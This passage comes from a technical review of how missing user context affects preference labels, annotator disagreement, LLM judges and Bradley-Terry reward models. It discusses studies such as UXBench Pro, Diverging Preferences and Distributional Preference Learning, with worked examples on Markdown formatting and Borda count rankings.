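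The second experiment put facts about the user into the question. With up to five such facts, the safety score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, so volunteering a few details made the advice somewhat safer. A judge without the user's full profile still overestimated the advice's safety, scoring it about a point higher.

### A judge with the wrong profile

A judge might change its verdict just because its prompt now describes somebody, accurately or not. Researchers can test this by giving the judge a profile that doesn't belong to the user.

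Hong, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench Pro*, included this test in a study of a widely used Chinese AI assistant. The researchers, from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, built 1,000 test cases from real conversations that had received negative feedback. Each case came with a profile of its user, which covered seven things:

- how often the user liked or disliked answers in the past 30 days
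- age group
- device tier, from low to flagship
- how heavily the user relied on AI
- life stage, such as student or retired
- region
- schooling

Unlike the profiles in the earlier experiments, these describe real people, though the researchers inferred some details from conversations and device information. The device category is less useful than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues treat it as an indicator of consumption, and it doesn't show screen size or whether the program displays Markdown.

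Seven assistants, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, answered the same requests with and without the profile. The judge was a reward model that compares two answers directly. Its makers had trained it on cases where users asked the assistant to try again, assuming that the users preferred the later answer. It judged each pair of answers with and without the profile. It also judged them in both orders, because swapping the order had changed 9.3% of verdicts in a pilot study. This design includes the combination that Malaviya and colleagues left out, where the assistant is told about the user but the judge isn't.

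Giving the judge the user's profile did not change which answer won more often. The judge preferred the answer written without the profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it didn't see the profile, and in 54.8% when it saw the true profile. So a judge without information about the user undervalues answers written for that user, by about 8 points in this case.

A scrambled profile removed 57% of the 7.7-point shift. About 4.4 points therefore depended on having the right person's details, and about 3.3 appeared even with the wrong ones. The match between user and profile explains somewhat more than half of the shift, though Hong and colleagues conclude that the match explains it, rather than the mere presence of a profile. The experiment with follow-up questions had no such control, so some of its effect on model judges could also come from the presence of any context, even one describing a different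 user.

The results varied widely between users. With the true profile, the judge preferred the tailored answer in 62.8% of comparisons for users who often gave feedback of both kinds and 61.3% for those who mostly gave dislikes. The figure was only 39.5% for users who gave no feedback and 38.1% for those who gave a little. These last two groups make up nearly two-thirds of the cases, so they pull the overall average down. When Hong and colleagues gave every feedback group equal weight, the judge preferred each kind of answer about equally often.

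The judge is a model, and its own habits may explain some of the pattern. The profile can include a statement that the user tends to be critical, and the judge may just be acting out that description. Answer length could matter too. Six of the seven assistants tended to write shorter answers when they had a profile, and the more an assistant shortened its answers, the worse its tailored ones did. GPT-5.5 was the exception, and the only assistant whose tailored answers won in every feedback group.

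The tailored answers won 50.2% of comparisons when there were no earlier messages in the conversation and 41.2% when there were some. Presumably the earlier messages had already revealed much of what the profile would have added.

### Do people want the tailored answer?

Human judges who know about the user often don't prefer tailored answers either. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) inferred facts about 47 people from their past chatbot conversations and had three annotators pick the facts that should influence the answer to a new request. Five models then wrote answers using those facts. The same annotators rated the tailored answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of comparisons.

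Model judges given the same information as the annotators rated the tailored answers higher than the annotators did. Some open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but such mentions barely affected the annotators' ratings.

Zhang and colleagues didn't have any annotators judge without the facts, so their study can't show how much the facts changed people's judgments. The annotators were also judging for strangers, and their ratings correlated only weakly with each other (about 0.33).

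Tailored answers may also lose because models tailor them badly. In user studies for *ELI-Why* (2025), a test of explanations for people with different educational backgrounds, GPT-4 struggled to write at the intended level. A judge who knows the reader may therefore be right to reject an explanation tailored to that reader.

### Predicting what real users chose

The most direct test is whether a judge that knows about the user agrees more often with that user's own choice. Hong and colleagues assembled 800 pairs of answers in which the user had shown a choice, either by asking for a new answer or by picking one of two. For the regenerated answers, this again relies on the assumption that users preferred the later version.

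Their reward model predicted the user's choice in 76.9% of cases without the profile and 81.9% with it. Most of the gain came from 200 pairs in which the better answer suited the user's preferred style, where accuracy rose from 62% to 76%. All 18 general-purpose models that the team tested as judges also improved on these pairs. But on pairs in which the better answer correctly recognised the user's current situation or underlying need, the profile didn't change the reward model's accuracy and made the general-purpose judges slightly less accurate on average.

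The reward model responded to the profile's content. Adding uninformative text changed accuracy by only 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facts in the profile changed it by about 7 points. In the style pairs, changing only the user's expertise shifted accuracy by 11 points, and changing the region had almost no effect. A stricter test of whether the model interpreted technical proficiency correctly found no significant effect, so the model may not have correctly interpreted every fact that affected its scores.

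Ten human annotators judged the same 800 pairs without seeing any profiles. On average, they matched the user's choice 82.7% of the time, slightly better than the reward model did with the profile. On the style pairs they reached 80.7%, compared with the model's 76%. Careful readers can apparently infer a good deal about what a user wants from the conversation, at least when it is long enough. In the main set of 1,000 cases, 63% had earlier messages, which a single question about antibiotics lacks. The 800 pairs had also passed a human check before the team included them, which may have removed some cases in which an outsider would guess wrong.

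## Why do annotators disagree about the same two answers?

Most preference datasets contain nothing about the user, but some include several annotators' judgments of the same two answers. Annotators who disagree may have imagined different users, so disagreement could help researchers find labels that depend on missing context. But annotators also disagree because their tastes differ or because one of them overlooked an error, and the votes alone don't show the reason.

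*Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to separate the causes of disagreement. It examines the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Until then, public datasets had either used one annotator per pair or merged several labels into one, so outsiders couldn't study where annotators disagreed.

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators who could also declare a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five annotators. Its annotators scored the answers instead of choosing between them, so Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the scores, treating a gap of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different answers and at least one had a significant preference. About 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2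 diverged.

A pair counts as diverging even when the vote is three to one. The share of diverging pairs also depends on how many people vote on each pair. If each annotator had an independent 20% chance of picking the less popular answer, three annotators would disagree on 48% of pairs and four would disagree on 59%. The number of annotators alone may explain some of the difference between the two datasets.

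### What the annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes of disagreement by reading 100 pairs of answers that annotators disagreed about from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign more than one cause to a pair.

| Cause | How the two answers differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail or explanation | 38% | 44% |
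| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | Creative style | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Expertise they assume | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals | Manner of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Caution about a risky request | 16% | 0% |
| Comply or refuse | Only one does what the user asked | 5% | 4% |
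| Capabilities | Only one treats the task as possible | 4% | 4% |

The percentages are rough. A figure of 20% has a margin of error of about 6 points if the percentages cover all 150 pairs that the team read from each dataset, and about 11 points if they cover only the last 50. The three readers also disagreed fairly often about the causes. Their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

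One of the format cases is a request to describe how hot pot differs between the Chinese cities of Chongqing and Chengdu. The first answer is a numbered list organised by feature, such as spiciness, broth and dipping sauces. The second has Markdown headings and a section for each city. A diner choosing between the two dishes can compare them point by point in the list, while a cook who has already chosen the Chengdu version would rather find everything about it in one place. An annotator who knew the user's purpose could tell which layout suited them, though a screen that doesn't render Markdown would count against the second answer for both readers.

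In the example about complexity, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. Both answers call it a thought experiment. One says it illustrates a problem Schrödinger saw with the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, and the other says it shows the seemingly absurd consequences of applying quantum mechanics. Which answer is better depends on how much physics the user knows. A physics student may want the name of the interpretation, but it would mean nothing to someone who has never studied physics. The prompt hints that the user is a beginner, but the annotators still disagreed.

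### Which disagreements would context settle?

Disagreements caused by underspecified tasks are the easiest to settle. For example, one prompt is just "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a common database program). The first answer describes the server in the first person, and the second shows a command prompt where the user can type. If the annotators had known that the user wanted to practise database commands, they would presumably all have picked the second.

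Annotators would still disagree about other pairs of answers, whatever description of the user they were given in almost all cases. One user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and two models each wrote plausible nonsense. Knowing the user's job, device and purpose wouldn't help annotators tell which verse the user would enjoy more.

Facts about the user don't help annotators spot mistakes either. Another user asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer suggested Pollard's rho algorithm, which factors numbers, and the other suggested the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Neither finds a generator, but an annotator needs to know number theory to see that.

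Verbosity and format are harder to classify because an annotator's preference may come from taste or from a guess about the user's context. Zhang and colleagues put them under response style, where they say preferences mostly reflect individual taste. In one of their examples, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator may choose the short answer because they always like short answers, or because they picture someone standing in a jewellery shop, and the vote is the same either way. If the user had mentioned that the recipient only wears silver, neither answer would have helped much.

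Under this taxonomy, missing context could explain anywhere from about a fifth of the disagreements to nearly all of them, depending mostly on whether context would settle disputes about length and format. Underspecified tasks and complexity together account for 20% to 30% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 22% to 32% in HelpSteer2, depending on how much the two categories overlap. If context would also settle every dispute about length and format, the upper limits rise to 88% and 100%.

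Zhang and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same counts, that most disagreements are not simple noise. This conclusion has better support, since errors appear in only 14% and 24% of the diverging pairs. But they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, without asking the annotators for their reasons or adding a description of the user to see which disagreements went away. When Malaviya and colleagues gave people such a description, with about nine facts per user, human agreement rose only modestly.

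Verbosity can account for a large share of disagreements even if it barely correlates with helpfulness ratings. If half the annotators want more detail and half want less, their preferences cancel out and the correlation is close to zero. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of only 0.06 for verbosity, compared with 0.94 for correctness, and concluded that verbosity had little influence on the ratings. But opposing preferences could also produce that figure, and it comes from the released data, after the team had removed the most disputed pairs.

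### When people disagree with themselves

Explaining disagreement by taste or context assumes that each annotator has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train assistants on human judgments.) They looked for cases in the PRISM dataset where the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and answers more than once on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 such comparisons, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

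In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the text was exactly the same each time. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to annotators having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, an annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

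These 44 cases can't show how common such instability is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. People may also be more consistent when they compare two answers than when they rate one, especially if one answer is clearly better. Still, a fuller description of the user seems unlikely to stop someone from giving the same greeting three different scores.

Annotators can also be consistent and still disagree because they interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Clearer instructions could help these annotators agree without any information about the user. HelpSteer2 did some of this during collection by clarifying how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself was unclear.

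Carelessness looks like a weaker explanation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read pairs of answers, and those who read less of an answer did not disagree more. Disagreement was more common when annotators took longer paths through the text and kept going back to earlier parts. They may have found the comparison difficult, but the reading patterns don't show why they read this way.

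Annotators can also agree on a label that is wrong for the user. If four annotators all picture an average adult, they may all choose the 500-word answer about antibiotics, which would be the wrong choice for a ten-year-old. A search for split votes would miss that pair.

### How a split becomes a single label

Developers usually combine the annotators' verdicts before training. With majority voting, a pair gets the same label whether three of four annotators prefer answer A or all four do. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what such a label measures when several answers are acceptable. For the hot pot question, the label could just measure which kind of reader most of the annotators imagined.

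The public release of HelpSteer2 was filtered more heavily than that. Wang and colleagues started with three annotators per pair and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. They then kept the three closest scores and, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, removed samples where these still differed by more than two points, about 10% of the samples. They also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Altogether, the team and its contractor discarded roughly half of all annotations.

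Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 during this process. Better instructions probably contributed, but some of the rise came from deleting the scores that disagreed most, which always increases agreement. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some differences could reflect subjectivity or individual preferences and chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise.

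This filter dropped only about 10% of samples, while 24% of pairs diverged. Even if every dropped sample was a diverging pair, more than half of the diverging pairs stayed in the release, with scores that no longer showed the full disagreement.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) applied a stricter filter to a second dataset built on the same answers. Annotators chose a winner directly, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues again dropped 10% of pairs for widely spread verdicts. They also left out the 22% whose average rounded to zero, such as a pair with verdicts of −1, −1 and 1, judging those preferences too uncertain to train on. But an average near zero could also mean that two groups of readers need different answers.

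The resulting reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. That suggests the filtering did no harm on this test. But each RewardBench item has a single correct winner, so the test can't measure whether a model has learned that some pairs have no single winner.

More recent work still treats much of the disagreement as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that close to 50% of the labels in some public datasets are noisy, which is about the error rate that choosing between the two answers at random would produce. It notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and proposes a way to train despite the noise. But if ambiguity caused the disagreement, some of the labels counted as noise may be right for a different user.

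*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) filters out logical errors and models legitimate disagreement as a range of scores. However, it counts disagreement as legitimate only if the annotators pick the same winner, as when one calls the losing answer normal and another calls it bad, so the hot pot case doesn't qualify.

### Reward models favour one side anyway

To see what a reward model learns from divided labels, Zhang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. They trained one on majority labels and the other on all the individual annotators' labels. They measured how strongly each model favoured the answer it scored higher, using the probability from the formula in the first section. The table shows the average probability for pairs that weren't in the training data.

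| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models favoured one answer about as firmly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. With majority labels from MultiPref, the average was 79.8% for diverging pairs, slightly higher than the 78.6% for pairs where annotators agreed. It was highest, at 82.0%, for the 74 test pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

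A model that predicts annotators' preferences can reasonably favor one answer even when annotators disagree about a pair, because many such pairs have a majority winner. If three out of four annotators prefer an answer, the model should give it a 75% probability. But a firm prediction doesn't distinguish such a pair from one where everybody agrees, so training pushes the assistant towards the winning answer about as strongly in both cases.

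Training on every label made the MultiPref model less confident on both unanimous and diverging pairs, but its average confidence on the two remained almost equal. This is partly because the model gives each answer a single score. The gap between two scores has to represent both how much better one answer is and how many people would agree, so the model has no separate way to indicate that an answer will divide readers.

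### Predicting how much people will disagree

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model that predicts a distribution for each answer instead of one score. The distribution is a bell curve with a mean, μ, which represents the typical annotator's opinion, and a standard deviation, σ, which represents how far opinions spread around it. The difference between two answers then also follows a bell curve:

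r_A − r_B ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The first term in the brackets is the mean of the difference and the second is its variance. The correlation ρ accounts for annotators giving similar answers similar scores. During training, the team set ρ based on the share of annotators who declared a tie.

The model uses this curve to predict the share of annotators who will give each verdict. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training moves the predicted shares towards the actual ones.

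Suppose two answers have the same mean. If the standard deviation of their difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% will call a tie, and about 23% will significantly prefer each answer. A Bradley-Terry model with equal scores would give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred in both cases.

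The team measured how well the new model identified diverging pairs using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a method gives a random diverging pair a higher disagreement score than a random pair on which people agreed, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For ordinary reward models, a smaller gap between the two answers' scores counted as a prediction of disagreement.

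On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels reached 0.458 and the new model reached 0.615. They predicted which answer annotators preferred about equally well, at 66.3% and 66.4%. On HelpSteer2, the new model reached 0.582, compared with 0.648 for a variant that predicts how many annotators will give each score from 1 to 5 and 0.488 for a model that predicts a single score. Distributional preference learning, an earlier method that also predicts a spread, reached 0.549 on MultiPref and 0.573 on HelpSteer2.

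The detector improves on the baseline but is still weak. At 0.615, it ranks the pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten, and part of the improvement comes from a baseline that was worse than chance. Larger models of the standard kind didn't solve the problem either. On MultiPref, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.494 and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron scored 0.400.

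A predicted spread also leaves out the reason for the disagreement. The model can learn to predict that people will disagree about the two hot pot answers, but not that the diner wants the list and the cook wants the headings. A developer could use the predicted spread to give less weight to a disputed pair, but would still need to know who the user is to choose the right answer.

Later researchers have continued to train on individual votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses votes from the MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM datasets. It turns each pair's votes into a fraction, so the model can treat a three-to-one split differently from a unanimous vote.

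### Model judges and clarifying questions

Model judges also tend to pick a winner when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a test built from arena prompts, and let it choose one answer or call a tie. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8% of pairs where annotators disagreed about which answer was better and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on one. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often when annotators disagreed (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

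This matters for assistants that ask what the user means when a prompt is underspecified. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to underspecified prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and used GPT-4o to separate the answers that asked for clarification from those that covered several interpretations. On average, a model judge scored the answers that asked for clarification 6.94 out of 10 and those that covered several interpretations 8.48.

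The judge's preference may sometimes be right, since someone who asks about the best team in the league might rather get three short answers than a question. But when a prompt has dozens of possible contexts, one question can save the user from reading a long answer that mostly doesn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues treat both strategies as valid, but have no ratings from the users themselves to show which would have been better in each case.

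They also looked for the same effect in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a model to judge answers to real user requests. They used their HelpSteer2 variant to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide annotators, and identified eight of them as underspecified. In six of those eight, one model asked for clarification, and that model lost five of the six comparisons. In another 21 of the 50, one model complied and another refused, and the judge scored the complying answer higher every time.

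Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they point in the same direction as the larger comparison. A developer who chooses models by such scores has a reason to train an assistant to guess rather than ask for clarification. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks, which would avoid penalising assistants that ask. It would also remove many of the prompts where asking is most useful, so the benchmark would no longer show which assistants ask well.

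## What does a reward model learn when the user is not recorded?

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each answer one score, even if the answer helps some users and hurts others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the ranking of these scores depends on how often each answer wins across all annotators, not on how much each annotator gains or loses.

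Their theory gives every answer a benefit u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, such as the user's screen or expertise, the identity of the annotator, or the instructions the annotator was following. A person with context z picks the answer with the higher benefit and tosses a coin if the two are equal. Since nobody records z, the labels reveal only an average over all the people who vote:

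p(a, b) = the share of people for whom u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share for whom they are equal

The Borda count of an answer is its average win rate against all the candidate answers:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) × Σ_b p(a, b)

Here A is the set of candidates and |A| is its size. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training scores answer a above answer b exactly when a has the higher Borda count, which is named after an 18th-century voting rule. At the best fit, the scores must predict as many wins for each answer as it actually had, so an answer with more total wins needs a higher score.

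Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the mathematics back to work by Ernst Zermelo and by Bradley and Terry, long before chatbots. It describes an ideal case with unlimited labels, every pair compared equally often, and a model free to give each answer any score. Real reward models, however, have to score all answers with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues survey proofs that a simple model with shared parameters can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers.

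### An invented example with Markdown

Suppose a developer collects votes on two versions of the same answer, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. In this invented example, the Markdown renders properly for 70% of users, who gain 1 unit of benefit from it. The other 30% see raw hash signs and asterisks, and lose 5 units.

If everyone votes for the version that is better for them, the formatted answer wins 70% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But 70% of users gain 1 from the formatting and 30% lose 5, so its average benefit is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. Training would push the assistant towards formatting that leaves its users worse off on average.

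The learned advantage would be 0.85 whether the 30% lost 50 units each or only a tenth of a unit. Majority labels make this worse, because every label on this pair then favours the formatted answer and the preferences of the 30% disappear from the data.

Real people are less consistent than these voters. If each person chose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who gain 1 would pick the formatted answer 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 would pick it 0.7% of the time. The formatted answer would win 51% of comparisons, for an advantage of only about 0.05. Because people with little at stake split their choices more evenly, inconsistent choices give some information about how much people care, but too little in this case to reverse the ranking.

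A developer who wants to maximise average benefit shouldn't assume that a reward model measures it. Other goals are also reasonable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a developer might prefer an answer that everyone finds acceptable to one that delights half its readers.

### When the two rankings agree

Ranking by wins and ranking by average benefit give the same order if hidden context affects every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues require each answer's deviations from its average benefit to be independent of the other answers' deviations and to follow the same distribution, with a mild condition on its shape. Annotators who misjudge every answer by a random amount would meet this requirement. It fails for Markdown formatting, because a screen that can't render Markdown affects only the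 formatted answer.

The rankings can differ even when the majority prefers the better answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this with an example of three answers and three groups of people. The table shows how much each group benefits from each answer.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
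| Average benefit | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Answer A has the highest average benefit and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. B still gets the highest score, because it beats C with 90%.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce these votes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives the exact condition for a perfect fit, and that condition implies that the odds must multiply. Here A beats B by 1.5 to 1 and B beats C by 9 to 1, so A would have to beat C by 13.5 to 1, but the actual odds are only 1.5 to 1. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.15 above A and predict that B wins 54% of their comparisons, when it actually wins 40%.

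The ranking also depends on which answers people compare. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) constructed a case with two equal groups of users and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model.

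In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group of users strongly favours long summaries, a second strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the higher average benefit, but the medium summary gets the top score. The effect is tiny when users don't always vote for the length they prefer, as the paper assumes: the medium summary wins just 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others. If users always voted for the length they prefer, it would win 67%.

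The researchers found a similar pattern in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The four options ran from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count ranked the third option first, though no political group did. "Not at all likely" had the highest average benefit. These were estimates for a survey question the researchers had selected, so they show that real opinions can produce the problem but not how common it is in chatbot data.

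### Why more votes don't help

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no training method can, in general, recover average benefit from the same labels. For example, if half of all users gain 3 from formatting and half lose 1, the average benefit is +1. If half gain 1 and half lose 3, the average is −1. The vote is 50–50 in both cases, so a developer can't tell which population they have, even with unlimited votes.

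To choose the best answer, a developer only needs to rank the answers by average benefit, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to recover this ranking. By the same proof, a developer cannot recover even the ranking without further assumptions about how people differ.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much average benefit can be lost in the worst case when users choose inconsistently and an answer's benefit to each user lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. With one comparison per user and many candidate answers, no method can then guarantee more than about 39% of the highest achievable average benefit. The proven guarantee for the Borda count is about 16%.

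The proof uses a small minority who gain a lot from one answer and a large majority who slightly prefer any other. The groups are sized so that every pair of answers splits the vote evenly, which makes the valuable answer impossible to identify. The results are limits on what could happen, and nobody has measured losses of this size in a real dataset.

The loss can be far larger if training also keeps the assistant close to its starting point, as training usually does. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases where the loss grows exponentially as voters become more consistent. In these cases, the answers the voters compared differ greatly from those the assistant tends to write. It is an open question whether the loss can also grow this way when the two sets of answers match.

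An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does achieve the best possible guarantee. It trains the assistant to write answers that people prefer as often as possible to those of its strongest competitor, rather than scoring each answer. This limits the damage in the worst case but doesn't measure how much anyone loses. It wouldn't help in the Markdown example, because the formatted answer wins most comparisons, so the assistant would always write it.

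The same limits apply to arena rankings, which score models with the Bradley-Terry formula. The top-ranked model could be much less useful on average than one further down. The ranking also depends on which models people compare, so Gölz and colleagues are concerned that the arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### When the affected users never vote

In the Markdown example, the 30% who see raw marks are among the raters. If every rater instead worked at a computer that renders Markdown, the formatted answer would win every comparison. Even a perfect measure of each rater's benefit would give an average gain of 1, because the data would include nobody who loses 5. A developer can't solve this by combining the labels differently.

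Wrong aggregation and unrepresentative raters are separate errors, though one dataset can have both. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students, so training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention it less. If the chatbot is meant only for its existing customers, the error is in the aggregation, which ignores how much the grant matters to the poorer ones. If it is meant for all students, the raters are also unrepresentative.

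The first step in fixing the sample is to recruit different people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse group of annotators, which includes a wide range of people, from a representative one, which includes them in roughly the right proportions. If 2% of raters saw raw marks, the group would be diverse in this respect but not representative.

Weighting can correct the proportions. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) tested this on judgments of whether tweets were offensive, by duplicating labels until the mix of annotators matched the target population. This made the models' probabilities more accurate. To raise the 2% to 30%, each label from that group would have to count about 21 times as much as a label from anyone else, so a few careless raters in the group could badly skew the results. Weighting can't help if the group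 has no raters at all.

Weighting also requires the developer to know which characteristic matters and to record it. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) extends the guarantee from Gölz and colleagues to several overlapping groups of users, but it has the same requirement, because someone has to specify the groups in advance. A developer who has never thought about how responses are displayed won't include a group for people who see raw Markdown.

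When people vote on answers to their own questions, as they do in an arena, both the questions and the preferences can depend on who is asking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and also prefer more technical answers. If only experts ask about a rare drug interaction, the labels can't show how a patient would judge the same answers.

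Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a version of this problem with helpfulness and harmlessness labels, and told their reward models which kind each label was. In the most extreme training set, all the helpfulness labels concerned ordinary requests and all the harmlessness labels concerned attempts to provoke harmful answers. When they swapped these combinations, the models picked the right answer just under 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Accuracy improved as the training data included more of the swapped combinations.

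Recording the user's context, such as each voter's profession, isn't enough if some kinds of user never judge some kinds of question.

### Detecting hidden context from the labels

Distributional preference learning (DPL), the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, tries to detect hidden context that nobody recorded. Its simpler version predicts a bell curve of scores for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, as the later model by Zhang and colleagues does. When a person prefers answer a to answer b, the training penalty is

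loss = −log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The penalty is small if a random score from a's curve is likely to be higher than one from b's. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

DPL needs only one label per pair, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained on labels from several annotators. DPL can learn the spread of an answer's score by comparing that answer with many others. If an answer beats some strong answers but loses to some weak ones, a wide curve fits those results better than a narrow one. DPL's formula also leaves out the correlation between the two answers' scores, which the model from Zhang and colleagues includes.

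Estimating a spread as well as a mean doesn't correct the ranking by itself. In the Markdown example, a 70% win rate requires the gap between the means to be 0.52 times the combined standard deviation. A gap of 0.52 with a deviation of 1 and a gap of 5.2 with a deviation of 10 fit equally well, and the formatted answer has the higher mean in both cases.

To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use

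r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + E[σ(a)²])

The numerator of r² measures how much the mean scores differ between answers, and the denominator adds to this the average variance within each answer's score distribution. An r² of 1 means the prompt and answer explain all the variation in scores, and a lower value means something else affects the labels.

They tested the measure on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators were told to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Refusing to explain how to steal a road sign is less harmful than explaining it but less helpful, so the two instructions can favour opposite answers. The reward model was trained on the combined data without the instruction behind each label.

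| Training labels | r² with a bell curve | r² with ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions of the method gave a clearly lower r² when the data combined the two instructions. In the bell-curve version, the variance within answers was about 12% of the variance between their means for the helpfulness labels and about 89% for the combined labels.

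But r² is hard to interpret without a comparison. The ten-score version gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone, and the bell-curve version gave the same value for the mixture. A developer with one unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know whether 0.53 indicated a problem.

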